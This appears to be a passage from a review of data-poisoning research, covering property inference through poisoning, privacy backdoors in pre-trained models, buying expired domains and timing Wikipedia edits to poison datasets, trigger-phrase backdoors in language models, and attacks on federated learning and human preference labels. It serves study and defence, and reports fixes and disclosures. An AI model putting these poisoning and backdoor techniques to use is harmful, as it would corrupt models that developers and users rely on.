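It can be difficult to decide what counts as a leak. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2022) points out that property inference is hard to separate from the purpose of statistical learning, which is to capture patterns in a population. A spam filter has to learn how often certain words occur in spam, but it can do its job without revealing how often a value occurs in a random column. The poisoning attack that exposes this therefore goes beyond what the task requires. Deleting sensitive columns would not prevent every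 such leak, since the attack on negative tone worked without a column for tone.

Inspecting the data is more promising. Chase and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone who could look at the training set might detect the poison. Each poisoned record looks plausible apart from a possibly wrong label, so checking records one at a time would catch little. An owner could more easily spot the poison by comparing label frequencies between contributors before training, because one contributor's negative messages would all be labeled spam, while everyone else's would be mixed. Companies that train under encryption to keep their mail private can't do this unless they build the comparison into the encrypted computation.

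Checking the finished model is a less reliable way to detect poisoning. In the experiments, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell gradually as the poison increased. Recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) tended to rise, because the poisoned model predicted label 1 more often. With 3% to 5% poison, an owner without a clean model for comparison could easily miss the change.

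### SNAP and attacks through pre-trained models

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the 2023 Symposium, presents an attack meant to reduce both the amount of poisoned data and the computing time needed. The team included Jagielski and Oprea from the 2018 regression paper. The attacker can add training data and knows the learning algorithm, the model's design, the features and the size of the training set, but not the clean records. In the main version, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores; another version uses only the predicted labels.

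SNAP bases the poisoning rate on the smaller candidate share, t₀. At a rate close to t₀, the poison changes most predictions for records with the property if the true share is t₀, but far fewer if it is t₁. The attacker converts each confidence score y into log(y/(1 − y)), which roughly follows a bell curve under each share, then fits the two curves and sets a threshold where they overlap least. Each shadow model supplies scores for many records, so the attacker needs at most four shadow models.

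With 0.4% poison, SNAP distinguished a property held by 1% of the census data from one held by 3.5%, with 96% accuracy. That is 25 times less poison than the 10% in the earlier preprint, mostly because the property is rarer. By the formula above, 0.4% poison makes up 29% of all records with the property if the true share is 1%, and 10% of them if it is 3.5%. In the email example, with 10% poison and shares of 30% and 70%, the corresponding figures are 27% and 14%. An attacker therefore needs less poison to gain a similar amount of influence over a minority than over a large group.

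Comparing the attacks on the same property measures progress better. With 3% of the training data poisoned, Chaudhari and colleagues' SNAP attack inferred the share of women in the census data with 91% accuracy. In the same tests, the 2022 attack reached 57%, and SNAP was 56.5 times as fast. Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for gender with the 2022 attack at the same poisoning rate, so the size of SNAP's advantage must depend heavily on the set-up. Some of it may also come from the confidence scores, which the older attack does not use.

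SNAP can also test whether a property occurs in the training data at all, such as whether anyone in it has a certain rare disease. With eight or fewer poisoned records, it was more than 95% accurate. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) cites work that does this without poisoning. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that also needs no poisoning, on language models fine-tuned (trained further) on private text. The attacker prompts the model many times, uses a classifier to mark which outputs show the property, and uses the share that do to estimate how common the property is in the training data.

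Poisoning can also strengthen attacks on individuals, such as membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set. In *Truth Serum* (2022), presented at another security conference, Tramèr and colleagues used poison to raise the share of members they could identify in an image data set from 7% to 59%, while misidentifying only 0.1% of non-members as members.

All of these poisoning attacks require the attacker to tamper with the private training set. *Rigging the Foundation*, a 2025 Symposium paper, presents an attack on pre-training instead. Many developers now take a pre-trained model that someone else has released and fine-tune it on their own data. The attacker manipulates the pre-training so that the fine-tuned model reveals more about who is in the developer's data.

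*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes a closely related attack. The attacker gathers the records it wants to test, uses them to tamper with a pre-trained model, and waits for a victim to fine-tune that model on private data. The attacker then queries the fine-tuned model to judge whether a given record was in the private data. The attacker needs to know the records in advance but does not add anything to the victim's data set.

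The same approach works for property inference. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured the attacks' success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks scored below 0.65 against models fine-tuned from a normal pre-trained model. They scored at least 0.89 when the team had tampered with the pre-trained model, even if only 10 of the victim's 10,000 records had the property.

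## Studies of what attackers can reach in real training systems

Studies of attacks on regression and on private training data assume that the poison is already in the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measured what an attacker who supplies up to a fifth of the data can do to a model, but not how easily an attacker could insert that much. Several later Symposium papers examine how much of a real system's training data an outsider could reach, and at what cost.

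In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, presented at the 2024 Symposium, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined what attackers could reach in datasets collected from the public web. They knew of hundreds of papers on the effects of poisoning but no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They suggested this might be because researchers had ignored how an attacker would get poisoned data into a training set.

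### Buying the websites behind a dataset

Maintainers of datasets with several hundred million pictures often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because the pictures are expensive to store and copyright or privacy law may forbid handing out copies. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, where they can change after the maintainer compiles the list. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired domain name and serves a different picture at the old address. The captions are part of the list, so the attacker cannot change them.

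To find out how much of ten datasets was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in them in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

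| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
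| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the list. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

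Buying domains that host a dataset's pictures can only affect people who download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests to those domains. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request for a picture with "not found", so they poisoned nobody's data.

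These figures measure access to the data, not the poison's effect on a trained model. The 0.01% benchmark came from earlier attacks on datasets about a hundredth of the size, in which the attacker could also write the captions. The team therefore tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They picked suitable captions whose pictures were on domains costing $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of the pictures, and trained an image-recognition model. Poisoning 0.00025% of the dataset made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted single pictures, which is a much smaller goal than making a model worse overall.

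The team also checked whether someone had already tried this attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. None of the few thousand domains they sampled from LAION-400M looked malicious.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Many language datasets include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so dataset builders use the snapshots it publishes. English Wikipedia starts a new one on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits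 this.

The attacker has to predict when the program will reach a given article. A snapshot takes nearly a day to make, but several copies of the program work through the articles in order of ID number, at about the same speed each time. Wikipedia also publishes each snapshot's start time. If the program reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it at about the same point in the next one. The team's predictions were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes, and the true times were uncertain by a similar amount. The team also studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

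Carlini and colleagues estimated from these measurements that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Their timing assumptions are cautious. They counted an edit as too late if the program might already have passed the article, and they gave editors until the latest possible moment to undo it. However, they also assumed that the attacker edits every article once, which they acknowledge that editing limits and bans would prevent. It is safer to read 6.5% as the chance that a well-timed edit survives. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would then need about 3,850 edits, or fewer by trying repeatedly or choosing articles that few people watch.

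Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets. The same method gave a higher figure than for English in 22 of 35, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

### The cost of closing these routes

To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's download program then discards any picture whose hash does not match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards harmless pictures that a website has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would leave a third of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes, would keep more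 of it, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit, assuming vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that lengthening this window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop edits that look valid to a human reader. The team had no comparable remedy for general web crawls, which have no trusted original version and no editor to undo changes.

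Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about their findings. Six of the datasets, the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions datasets (CC-3M and Conceptual 12M), now come with hashes of the images. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

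### How much poison a language model needs

The Symposium paper tested only image models, so the evidence on language models comes from work published elsewhere. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), presented at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They pre-trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it to turn it from a text predictor into a chatbot. The attacker could add documents at random places in the pre-training text, but did not know the model's design and had no influence over the fine-tuning.

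The poison consisted of invented chats. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour one product over another or to get a fact wrong. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while answers to prompts without it looked normal. This attack also persisted after fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens.

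The attack on beliefs had a measurable effect, but that is a modest standard. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, which does not show how often it would give users the false one. The failed attack is also inconclusive. Its trigger did not make the models less safe, but it often made their answers incoherent, and the team thought that better-trained models might have learned the intended behaviour.

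Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically reach a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the text used for OLMo, the open model they copied, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of the text. But reaching 6.5% would mean editing every article. To reach 0.1% this way, an attacker would have to edit more than a third of English Wikipedia's articles before a single snapshot and fill the edited articles entirely with poison. A rate of 0.001% would require editing about one article in 270, which is more plausible but still means thousands of edits.

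A percentage may be the wrong measure of how much poison an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacking larger models takes more poisoned documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those at the two largest sizes, received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The other half, all at the two smaller sizes, received half or double that number of tokens per parameter. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger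 and a run of random tokens.

At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The required number could therefore vary between sizes by up to two and a half times, but the amount of clean text grew by much more. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison.

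They found the same pattern when a backdoor switched a model from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues did not realistically fine-tune their poisoned pre-trained models, so they did not show that 250 documents would affect a finished chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) wrongly credits them, along with Zhang and colleagues, with showing that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning. It correctly identifies a gap in both studies, which is that they looked only at the text a model writes. A poisoned agent, a model that can act on a computer, could do more harm, but the backdoor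 would have to survive all of the agent's training and cause an action.

An attacker can clearly reach 250 documents more easily than 0.1% of the web, but the simplest attack, gibberish, is also among the easiest to filter out. Zhang and colleagues think filters for improbable text might catch gibberish but would probably miss false product comparisons written in good English. Neither team tested whether filters would do this.

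### Federated learning with a realistic number of attackers

Some companies use federated learning to train models on data that never leaves users' devices. A server sends a shared model to many participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the change, and the server averages the changes. Google uses this method to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Any user can tamper with their own data, so these models seem easy to poison.

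*Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argues that most research has greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning. It points out that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, the devices that take part in training. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost more than $6 billion.

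They consider two attackers realistic. The first only changes the data on a device, for example by giving examples false labels, and might control up to 0.1% of clients. The second breaks into the device's software and can send the server any change it likes, which is model poisoning rather than just data poisoning. They put the limit for this attacker at 0.01% of clients. Both limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions with specialists. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. Compromising that many would cost $2.5 million before paying anyone to write the attack, which a government could afford.

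The team designed stronger versions of both attacks and aimed them at a server that simply averaged the changes, with no defence. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
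| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The damage is limited largely because the server picks only a few clients for each round, and most rounds include no attacker. Still, the team calls the system "highly robust", which is generous if it loses ten points of accuracy. Their results section instead reports a loss of about two points for the same case. Elsewhere, to explain why such attacks matter, they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant and hard for a company to notice.

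Shejwalkar and colleagues' case is stronger when the server has a basic defence. Norm-bounding shrinks any client's change to the model that is larger than a set limit, and it requires almost no extra computation. With this or either of two more elaborate defences, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point under realistic limits on attackers. Capping the amount of data each client may use also made data poisoning nearly harmless. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that production systems have little need for the more computationally demanding defences other researchers had proposed. They tested only availability attacks, so the conclusion does not extend to backdoors.

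The 2025 Symposium paper *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues) reached a less reassuring result with equally few attackers. It studied systems that sort clients into groups with similar data and train a model for each group, which helps when one shared model would suit few clients. The attack first causes the server to group dissimilar clients together, then widens the gap between what each client needs and what the group's model provides. The attacker does not need to know the defence or anything about the honest clients.

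With 0.1% of clients compromised, the attack harmed around 4% of clients, or about 40 victims per attacker. At worst, it harmed 54% of clients and reduced accuracy by 48%. Against FLTrust and FLAME, two established defences, it still harmed up to 38% of clients in one of the systems tested, with losses of 18% to 38%.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the overall accuracy of a single shared model. Vo and colleagues attacked the grouping step, which a single-model system does not have, and counted the clients who were worse off. If 4% of clients lost 48 points of accuracy each, the average would fall by less than two points, so a company that monitored only the average could miss the attack.

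### Flipping human preferences

Chatbot developers also collect data by hiring people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* treats these later stages of training as out of reach for ordinary web users. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), which appeared at the 2025 Symposium, Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily reach these stages by signing up as a worker, bribing one, or creating fake accounts. They did not measure how hard this would be.

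Their attacker can reverse a limited number of choices but cannot add comparisons or alter the answers. The goal is to make the reward model score certain target answers higher or lower. Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer y to answer x with probability

Pr(y preferred to x) = e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

where R is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training finds the scores that best explain the recorded choices, so reversing a choice pulls the two scores the opposite way. It also affects similar answers, because the model scores them by their shared features.

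Wu and colleagues tried two ways to pick which choices to reverse. The first uses gradients, as the 2018 regression attack did, but treats each choice as a number that can change gradually, then converts the result back into whole reversals. The gradient calculation requires too much computation for large neural networks, so the team first compressed the answers into fewer features. The second, simpler method reverses comparisons involving answers that closely resemble the target. It often did as well as the gradient method and sometimes much better.

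The team tested both on simulated robots, video games, product recommendations and safety training for LLaMA-7B, a language model. In many cases, the best attack succeeded almost every time with 1% to 10% of the choices reversed, though results varied widely between tasks. In the safety test, reversing 0.3% was enough for nearly 100% success, and the poisoned reward model affected the language model trained with it. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% would be 300, which one worker could supply. But a worker sees only the comparisons the developer assigns, while the strongest attacker in the paper can choose from the whole set. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew and could change only part of the data. They call this "black-box", a third meaning of the term after the two used in 2018 and 2022.

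None of the defences tested, all designed for other kinds of poisoning, worked consistently. In the safety test, the attack remained nearly 100% effective. Preferences are especially hard to check because they have no correct answer, so a reversed choice can look like an unusual opinion. Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *PoisonBench* that larger language models were not always more resistant to poisoned preferences, and that the effect of size differed between model families.
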